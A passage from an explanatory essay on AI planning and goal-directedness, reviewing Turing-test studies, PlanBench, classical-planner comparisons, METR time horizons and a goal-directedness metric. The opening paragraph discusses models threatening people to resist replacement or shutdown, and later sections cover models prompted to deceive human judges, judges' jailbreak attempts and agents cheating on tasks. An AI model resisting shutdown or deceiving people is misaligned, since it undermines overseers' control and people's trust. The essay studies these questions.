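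Mitchell grants that models with access to a bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". The two explanations differ most in what they suggest developers should do. If the threats come from a familiar story, then training the model to play a character who accepts being replaced, and removing the cues that start the story, should work in most situations. If they come from reasoning about how to achieve a goal, a model might behave well in every scene that resembles its training and still resist when a new task gives it a reason to. Testers could look for this by keeping the goal and the threat of shutdown but removing the secret, the villain and the email explaining the way out. They could then see whether the model looks for another route when one is closed.

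## GPT-4.5 in the three-party Turing test

Unlike Lemoine and Roose, the judges in a Turing test do not know whether they are talking to a machine. Since 2023, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen have used such tests to measure how often large language models can deceive people. In their best-known result, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the real human.

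Jones and Bergen began with two-party tests. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they ran a public online game in which GPT-4, with its best prompt, passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they ran a controlled experiment in which GPT-4 passed 54% of the time and ELIZA 22%. Judges in these tests recognised real people only about two-thirds of the time, so it is hard to say how good 54% is.

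The three-party test avoids this problem because its baseline is 50%. Jones and Bergen reported two such experiments in a March 2025 preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They added a third in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in PNAS in May 2026.

### Two experiments with five-minute chats

Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiments, publicly recording their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 126 participants, all undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who were about 21 on average and received course credit. The second repeated the procedure with 158 people, aged 39 on average, from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

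Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and one to a machine, and sent the first message in each. Messages then alternated, each limited to 300 characters. The machine replied after a short delay that depended on the length of the messages. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were and why. Judges did not learn after a round whether they had been right.

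The experiment produced 1,023 games. A typical conversation contained eight messages, so a judge usually had to decide based on about four replies from each witness.

The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and a modern version of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that judges were trying. If judges had been guessing at random, ELIZA would also have scored about 50%, and the experiment could not have shown anything about the other machines.

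### The persona prompt

All three language models received a basic prompt that introduced the Turing test and included the line "Your goal is to convince the interrogator that you are a human." It also contained the instructions that human players saw, a description of the chat interface, news from after the model's training, and facts that the other participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the current psychology courses.

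Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 with a persona prompt, which combined this information with an instruction to write as an introverted person of about 19 who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose this prompt and these two models because they had done best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

| Witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall pass rate | Games |
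|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA-3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA-3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

A persona prompt describing a shy teenager doubled GPT-4.5's pass rate. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, were the same with either prompt, so its ability to plan was also the same, and the higher pass rate is not evidence of better planning. The prompt also affected how GPT-4.5 compared with LLaMA-3.1, which was level with it under the basic prompt but 17 points behind it under the persona prompt.

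The persona prompt mostly told the model how to sound, and part of sounding like an ordinary 19-year-old is hiding how much one knows. It therefore differs from prompts that help a model use an ability it already has. A model may solve more mathematics problems if the prompt tells it to work step by step, for example, but we still think that the problems test mathematical ability.

The basic prompt is closer to a test of planning, because it sets a goal and leaves the model to find a way to reach it. A good planner might reason that judges expect a chatbot to be polite, fluent and well informed, and decide to write short, careless messages. GPT-4.5 didn't do this well enough, and judges picked the real person in almost two-thirds of those games. In the persona condition, the researchers had already worked out what kind of character would be convincing. Bergen draws a similar distinction in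 UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying the models can appear humanlike but may be less good at working out "what it would take to appear human-like".

I don't think this failure is strong evidence about planning either. Companies train their models to write like helpful assistants, and that habit may have outweighed one sentence about a goal. The model might have been able to come up with the shy teenager but never tried.

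### What 73% means

A perfect imitation would be judged human 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, so judges were reacting to some real difference between it and the people, but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing their verdicts would have identified the human 73% of the time.

Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that the test compares each witness with the judge's idea of what people and machines are like. A machine can match the judge's idea of a person better than a real person does, particularly if the person is bored or writes stiffly. They also suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

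The result for LLaMA-3.1 is less secure. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its rate is not significantly below 50%, a standard that is easier to meet when there are few games. GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt technically met it with 42% among the Prolific judges, because over 76 games a machine with a true rate of 50% could plausibly score as low as about 41%. LLaMA-3.1's 45% with undergraduates passed in the same way. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that it is difficult to prove there is no difference, which is partly why they included ELIZA. They also tested whether any machine scored significantly above 50%, and GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt did so in both groups.

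The scores in the table also depended on who was judging. LLaMA-3.1 scored about 20 points higher with Prolific judges than with undergraduates, under either prompt. The undergraduates may have been better at identifying the AI because they were talking to fellow students and could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus.

### ELIZA level with GPT-4o

ELIZA's pass rate was two percentage points higher than GPT-4o's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o can write working programs, translate between dozens of languages and explain a legal contract, while ELIZA rearranges the user's sentences. GPT-4o would have scored far higher than ELIZA on a test of any of those abilities.

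ELIZA was about 1.1 times as likely as GPT-4o to fool a judge in these games. Because this likelihood ratio is so close to 1, a win is almost no evidence of which of the two was playing. GPT-4.5 was twice as likely to win with the persona prompt as without it. A win is therefore stronger evidence about the prompt than about whether the machine was a 1960s script or a modern language model.

Jones and Bergen report that GPT-4o did far better in an earlier two-party test, where 77% of judges took it for a human when it had a persona to play. The tests were of different kinds, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the prompt, but GPT-4o's 21% was clearly not the limit of what it could do.

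Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it was a poor chatbot. They expected a modern AI system to be helpful and courteous, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." They relied on their own assumptions about AI, much as ELIZA's users in 1966 read into the program an understanding it lacked.

### What judges asked about

Jones and Bergen classified what judges did in each game, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about someone's day or job, and in 50% they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. In 19% they asked outright whether the witness was human, and in 13% they tested whether it knew about its situation, such as the weather or the chat interface.

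Judges asked about knowledge and reasoning, a category that includes current events, in 12% of games. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3% of conversations in Jones and Bergen's recent studies included any logic or mathematics. If that share holds for these two experiments, it comes to about 30 of the 1,023 games. Jones and Bergen classified judges' strategies and their reasons, but neither classification has a category for planning. A request to plan a journey and then revise it after a cancelled train would have been counted under another heading. Judges asked each witness only about four questions, so few could have set such a problem and followed it through.

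The reasons judges gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error, and the way the conversation went (23%), such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Results were similar in the earlier public game, where judges based 35% of decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27% on social and emotional traits.

When judges considered knowledge, they often took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. One chose a witness "because they made an error", and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. Getting a sum wrong, as the witness does in Turing's sample dialogue, would still have been a good strategy in 2025.

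Judges were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these methods made judges more accurate or whether better judges happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about things like falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. Undergraduates asked more logic and mathematics questions than the Prolific judges and were more accurate, but they were also more accurate with almost every other kind of question.

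### Short chats and untrained judges

Marcus credits the researcher Toby Ord with quickly pointing out that the paper's fine print made it less convincing. Marcus himself objects that the bar was artificially low, and that fooling many people for a few minutes doesn't mean a machine "could fool a trained judge for hours". He also stresses that ELIZA beat ChatGPT "straight from the box". This is a little unfair, since GPT-4o was level with ELIZA. But GPT-4o wasn't straight from the box either, and it did no better than ELIZA even with instructions to convince the judge.

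Some readers had similar doubts. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, one commenter reported trying the researchers' public website and identifying the human in two questions. The first was "Hi, how many words are there in this sentence?" The machine answered eight, and repeated that answer after claiming to have recounted. The human correctly answered nine and seemed puzzled that anyone would check. This was one game, and the commenter didn't know which model the site had used.

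Another commenter replied that models had now met the terms of Turing's forecast. This seems correct, since GPT-4.5 and LLaMA-3.1 exceeded its 30% mark even without a persona. ELIZA's 23% fell below that mark, although a third commenter had claimed that it would have passed by Turing's terms in 1966.

The third experiment in the PNAS paper addresses the complaint that the chats were too short. Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people through Prolific, lengthened the chats to 15 minutes and stopped judges from finishing early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used the chat version of GPT-5 with the same kind of persona prompt. GPT-5 passed in 59% of 150 games, LLaMA-3.1 in 56% of 151, and ELIZA in 17% of 95.

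Ordinary judges still could not identify the human when given three times as long. But the experiment does not show whether GPT-4.5 would have kept its 73%, and GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant. LLaMA-3.1's score fell nine points from the 65% it had with Prolific judges in the five-minute games. That could be chance, though judges in the shorter games also did better against LLaMA-3.1 when they talked for longer.

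The complaint about judges remains mostly unanswered. In the three-party experiments, people who said they knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at spotting them, which is some evidence against the idea that a little expertise would be enough. However, in the 2023 public game, accuracy did rise with knowledge about language models and with the number of games played. Nobody in the later experiments received training, feedback or a reward for being right. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology, offering incentives and running conversations of an hour or more, which would be much closer to the test in Yudkowsky's prediction.

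Marcus prefers a different test, a "comprehension challenge" in which a machine watches a television programme and answers questions about it. For the series *Succession*, it might have to explain who is lying to whom and why. Such questions would require the machine to follow somebody's plan, though not to make one. Marcus estimated that doing this properly would cost $25 million to $50 million, and nobody had funded it when he wrote.

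### A hotel full of judges

Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) redesigned the test in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, putting people and language models together in anonymous group chats. Software assigned participants to groups of four, who talked for three minutes about anything they liked. Everyone, including the models, then said which of the others were human, without knowing how many humans there were. Seventeen people took part. The models, which anyone can download, were fairly small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable systems.

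People were 72% accurate and the machines 47%. The paper compares these scores with 12.5% for random guessing, because it counts an answer as correct only if it names all the humans in the room and nobody else. The other figures make me doubt that comparison. About half of the participants whom people labelled human were human, and people found about 66% of the humans. If these two figures and the 72% all describe judgments about single participants, about 28% of the participants judged were human, and calling everyone a machine would also have been right 72% of the time.

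The differences in style are clearer. People wrote about five words per message, and the machines wrote more than three times as many. The machines also sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made half as many spelling mistakes. The Turing Hotel measures whether a program can blend into a group chat, which seems to depend largely on writing less.

### Machines that imitate other machines

Mitropolsky and colleagues removed people from the test entirely. In their Generalized Turing Test, a judge B talks to a hidden partner, which is either another copy of B or a different system, A, that is pretending to be B. The two cases are equally likely. A passes against B if

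Pr(B guesses correctly) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance for doing slightly better than chance.

The researchers ran 2,160 trials among nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model's score averaged its success at fooling others and its success as a judge. The resulting ranking roughly matched established rankings of the models' abilities, although the test had no fixed questions. This supports Turing's idea, since it suggests that an imitation game can track ability when the judges can ask hard questions. Of the conversations in which judges probed in this way, 62.6% included at least one question about science, mathematics, logic, coding or facts. The models also relied on style, and very few of these conversations tested knowledge or reasoning without also probing style or identity.

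Another of their experiments bears on Marcus's objection. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude detected it 40% of the time after one turn and 90% of the time after three or more. Gemini nearly always fooled a much weaker judge, Ministral 8B, however long they talked. These figures come from few trials, but they suggest that 15 minutes might not have helped Jones and Bergen's judges much, because extra time is useful to judges who know how to use it.

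The scores still depend on familiarity as well as ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove this with an example in which B asks its partner for a password that every copy of B has stored. A system with all of B's abilities could fail because it had never seen the password. So the researchers also tried a version in which A may question a copy of B before the game. Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus then went from easy to detect to almost undetectable, and a single question could be enough. As with the persona prompt, the same model did much better once it had the right information about whom to imitate.

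Fooling and judging were also different skills. GPT-5.4 fooled other models about 91% of the time, more than any other model, but was right only 55% of the time as a judge. The paper has "interactive agents" in its title, but it defines an agent as any procedure that exchanges messages in turns and uses randomness. That definition doesn't require goals, and a version of ELIZA that chose among its replies at random would satisfy it.

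## PlanBench and tests of planning

Judges in Turing tests rarely set planning problems, and a judge who did would have to decide alone whether the answer was good. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI more than fifty years old, write problems with exact rules and use a program to check the answers. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, brought this method to language models in *PlanBench*. They worried that everyday tasks could not show whether a model was planning or remembering. A model that writes a sensible plan for a birthday party may have worked out the steps or recalled them from the many party plans in its training text.

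### A problem solved by hand

Most of PlanBench's published results come from Blocksworld, where one hand moves coloured blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack one from another block, put one down on the table, or stack one on another block. It holds one block at a time and can take only a "clear" block, meaning one with nothing on top.

One problem begins with two stacks of blocks, red on blue and yellow on orange. The goal is to put orange on red. Yellow is in the way, so it has to move first.

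| Step | Action | Must be true before | True afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack yellow from orange | Yellow is clear and on orange; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow; orange is clear |
| 2 | Put down yellow | The hand holds yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| 3 | Pick up orange | Orange is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds orange |
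| 4 | Stack orange on red | The hand holds orange; red is clear | Orange is on red; the hand is empty |

The checker works through a plan in the same way. It begins with a list of the facts that are true at the start, such as "yellow is on orange". Before each action, it checks that the list contains the facts the action requires, and if one is missing, the plan fails. Otherwise it deletes the facts the action makes false and adds those it makes true. After the last action, it checks whether the list contains the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reproduces the Blocksworld rules in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the notation that checkers read. In these rules, "pick-up" requires three facts (the block is clear, it is on the table, the arm is empty), deletes all three and adds that the arm is holding the block.

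A model might begin its plan with "pick up the orange block" and explain in excellent English why this is the quickest route. The checker would reject the plan at the first step, because "orange is clear" is not in the list, and would give no credit for the explanation.

GPT-4 solved this problem in six steps. It also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table, which was unnecessary but legal, so the plan counts as correct. PlanBench has a separate task that asks for an optimal plan, and the two extra steps would have made GPT-4's answer wrong there.

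### GPT-4 and the disguised blocks

GPT-4 wrote valid plans for 206 of 600 small Blocksworld problems (34.3%), each with three to five blocks. The older InstructGPT did so for 41 (6.8%). Planning reliably requires predicting what actions will do, and GPT-4 did badly at this too. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave it a sequence of actions and asked what arrangement would result, it was right 31.8% of the time.

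The benchmark also includes disguised versions of its problems, which replace the names of objects, actions and relations with misleading words or random strings. In Mystery Blocksworld, the actions have names such as "attack", "succumb" and "overcome" (*AlgoPilot*, 2026). If "attack" stood for "pick up", the rules would still state when one may attack an object and what changes afterwards, but the word would not suggest lifting a block. Each disguised problem has the same solution as the original, move for move. A classical planner, a program that searches for a sequence of legal actions, does equally well on both versions.

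Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared ten language models. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B did best on the plain version, solving 62.6% of the problems. On the disguised version, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned only refusals, which said that an answer would be harmful, and each of the other nine models solved less than 5%. GPT-4 solved one of 600 disguised problems, or 26 when the prompt included a worked example. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the dictionary for turning the strange words back into ordinary ones, it solved 10%. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translation with planning should have come close to its plain score.

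GPT-4's conversation did not reveal its weakness at planning. It passed for human in about half its games in the public Turing test of 2023, when it could not reliably rearrange five blocks.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati concludes from results like these that training a language model to continue text gives no reason to expect it to learn principled reasoning. He argues that the model can still produce plausible plans by "approximate retrieval", recombining plans that people have written without working out whether the new plan would work. He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", after older programs that predicted each word from the few before it. He also compares them to a giant, unreliable memory that serves people as an external System 1, the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thought,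 whereas planning belongs to the slow, deliberate System 2.

If this account is right, a system that relies on retrieval should fail when the wording is unfamiliar, even if the logic is unchanged. The models did fail this way on Mystery Blocksworld.

Adrian (2025) reports in *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?* that Yann LeCun, another skeptic and a pioneer of modern neural networks, reshared two papers making similar arguments, one of which held that large language models "cannot form plans". In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, Marcus traces his own criticism to a December 2012 New Yorker article, in which he wrote that deep learning had no obvious way of performing logical inferences.

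The argument was well supported for the models of 2023, but it combines two claims. The first, that fluent text is poor evidence of planning, holds however well later models plan. The second, that language models *cannot* plan, is about what this kind of system can ever learn, so a single language model that plans well would refute it.

### o1-preview

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Within about a week, Kambhampati's group found that it solved 97.8% of the plain Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the mystery ones. The researchers suspected that the mystery vocabulary might by then be in the training data, so they replaced it with random strings. On that version o1-preview still solved 37.3% of the problems, while earlier models had solved none.

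o1 solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems, which needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could reach the goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and offered a complete, and necessarily wrong, plan for 54. It cost about $42 per 100 problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 of the standard problems in about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) showed that combining o1 with an outside checker raised its scores and guaranteed that any plan they produced together was correct.

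The skeptics themselves documented the change, calling it "a quantum improvement", and wrote that OpenAI seemed to have trained o1 to be an approximate reasoner, whereas earlier models were approximate retrievers.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

The doubts returned in June 2025, when Apple researchers tested the new reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. The most discussed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks (31 moves) and began to fail at about eight (255 moves). Giving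 the models the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote shorter reasoning, although they had room for more.

Marcus welcomed the paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) as support for his own long-standing criticism and for Kambhampati's view that the intermediate text of reasoning models is overrated.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. His strongest point concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple set such puzzles anyway and scored the models as failing. This was a clear mistake, but it doesn't explain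 Claude's failures with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

Lawsen also argued that long answers had run into output limits. He estimated ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, so a 64,000-token limit allows a full solution for up to about 12 disks. But the failures began at eight disks, where the solution takes about 2,500 tokens. He suggested that the models chose to stop early, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but it can't explain those in which Claude made an illegal move about 100 moves into a ten-disk puzzle.

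When he asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well. He ran too few trials for firm statistics, and the program is a standard exercise that a model could easily have memorised. The models could state the method in his test, but in Apple's they could not reliably carry it out over hundreds of moves, which many people can't do either.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time so that answer length no longer mattered, but the model still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. On River Crossing, with only solvable puzzles, Gemini brought 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four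 or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. The length of a solution is therefore a bad measure of how hard it is to find, and Apple's general conclusion about reasoning had relied on that measure.

### Language models against LAMA

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the most thorough comparison with classical planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they later extended to newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and lift scheduling. Some Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The language models had one attempt at each problem and no tools.

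Their opponents included Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 competition, and LAMA, a widely used planner. LAMA guides its search by "landmarks", facts that must become true at some point in any successful plan. In the four-block problem above, "orange is clear" is a landmark. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
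| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the improvement between them largely to training on problems that require reasoning.

Gemini's intermediate text showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, for example by identifying Sokoban from the pattern of the rules. It never recognised the other four, yet in those it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than the 141 it had solved with the original ones. That result is very hard to explain if Gemini was only retrieving remembered plans.

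The gain is uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 problems about coordinating planetary rovers, while LAMA, a classical planner, solved 34. The classical planners ran on one processor core and often needed only seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 requires over 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory.

Later results are mixed. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report that Gemini 3 Pro found shortest possible plans for Blocksworld problems with over 100 goal blocks, while LAMA struggled at about 25. They work at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and their claim that it follows the optimum almost perfectly is generous. In that series it solved about 58% of the problems and found a shortest plan for 21%. The latter share fell to 10% when each tower contained two goal blocks, which meant that clearing the towers one by one was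 no longer the best strategy.

Smaller models still show the old weaknesses. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions. Larger size and longer reasoning made the models better at judging whether an action is legal and what it changes, but hardly better at judging whether a state can be reached. o1-preview had similar trouble with impossible goals. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary step by step, and the success rate of the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. Familiar wording still helps, though less than in 2023, when models' success depended almost entirely on it.

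### From "cannot plan" to "safe"

A Turing test would scarcely have registered this gain, because judges so rarely ask for a plan.

The early failures gave only temporary grounds for thinking that the extinction argument doesn't apply to language models. GPT-4 could fairly be described as unable to plan, and so as lacking one of the properties in Carlsmith's first premise, which the argument seems to require. But this was lasting reassurance only if the weakness was permanent, and the support for that was Kambhampati's point that learning to continue text does not teach a system to reason. Developers then changed the training, and within about two years of the first GPT-4 results, language models were level with LAMA. Kambhampati now studies these newer models too. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) discusses their promise and limitations, and in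 July 2026 he gave a talk, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*, at a workshop on planning with language models.

A high score on these tests doesn't show that a system has goals of its own. The planning program LAMA has solved such problems better than most people for years, and its only objective is the goal in the file it receives. The tests also supply the complete rules and a full description of the starting position, and every permitted action succeeds. A system planning a real project has to find out most of the rules for itself and notice when a step has gone wrong.

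## AI agents judged by what they do

An AI agent has to deal with much that planning benchmarks leave out. It consists of a language model and a program that van Duijn and colleagues call a harness. The harness gives the model a task, runs the commands it writes, shows it the results and prompts it for the next step, without a person guiding it. If a command fails, the model sees the error message and can try something else. A record of these attempts is better evidence of planning and goal-directedness than a five-minute chat.

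### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would take to do the work. METR researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure.

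The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Each agent gets six attempts at every task. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent seems to have cheated and re-score them where necessary.

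Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which we can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with an h of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has a predicted one-in-three chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

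The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The chance of success is also not 50% on every task at the horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From minutes to a working day

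| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. METR added the last two models later. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the results of recent models by up to about a fifth, so the January figures for those models are somewhat high. GPT-5's horizon had been about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set of tasks, so the estimates also depend on which tasks are used.

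Even so, an increase from 3.5 minutes to 12 hours in just under three years is about 200-fold, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. METR's 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the entry for Mythos Preview shows only that it had reached the end of the scale. In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were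 still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This unevenness matters for Carlsmith's first premise. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Carlsmith's list of abilities that confer power includes hacking and engineering, which often allow such checks. It also includes business and military strategy, where results may take years to arrive and be hard to interpret.

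In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons are misleading even for research and programming. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how they use AI internally. He says real work is messier than the tests, and that agents can handle only much shorter pieces of it than the charts suggest. METR agrees with part of this. It has found that agents succeed substantially less often when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check, and it compares its human times to those of a new hire who doesn't know the project, not an experienced colleague.

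In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens the idea that each doubling is an equal step, but it doesn't make recent progress look smaller, since the later doublings were harder.

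These objections bear more on how far ahead we can extrapolate than on whether the systems can plan. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent cannot plan all of this work at the start and has to revise its plan as it goes. A long horizon is therefore much stronger evidence of planning than a high pass rate in a Turing test. But METR supplies the goal, and the horizon does not measure how hard an agent tried.

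### Ability and the use of ability

Two agents might fail the same task for different reasons, one because it couldn't do better and the other because it stopped too soon. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

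GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

A model that chooses at random scores 0 for goal-directedness, and one that uses its full ability scores 1, even if that ability is low. Suppose a model builds a tower 17 cm high. If random choices would give 15 cm and full use of its ability 18 cm, its goal-directedness is two-thirds.

The score a model would get by fully using its abilities is hard to determine, so Everitt and colleagues estimated it from smaller tasks. In one experiment, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was typically off by about 10%, so a good estimate needed several. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made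 errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that looked tallest. If the model's own towers were shorter than the simulated builder's, it had not fully used the measuring ability it had shown.

Other tasks required two towers of nearly equal height. In one of these, the software replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction.

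Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 11.32 cm for one, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it did not, and it built a poor arrangement.

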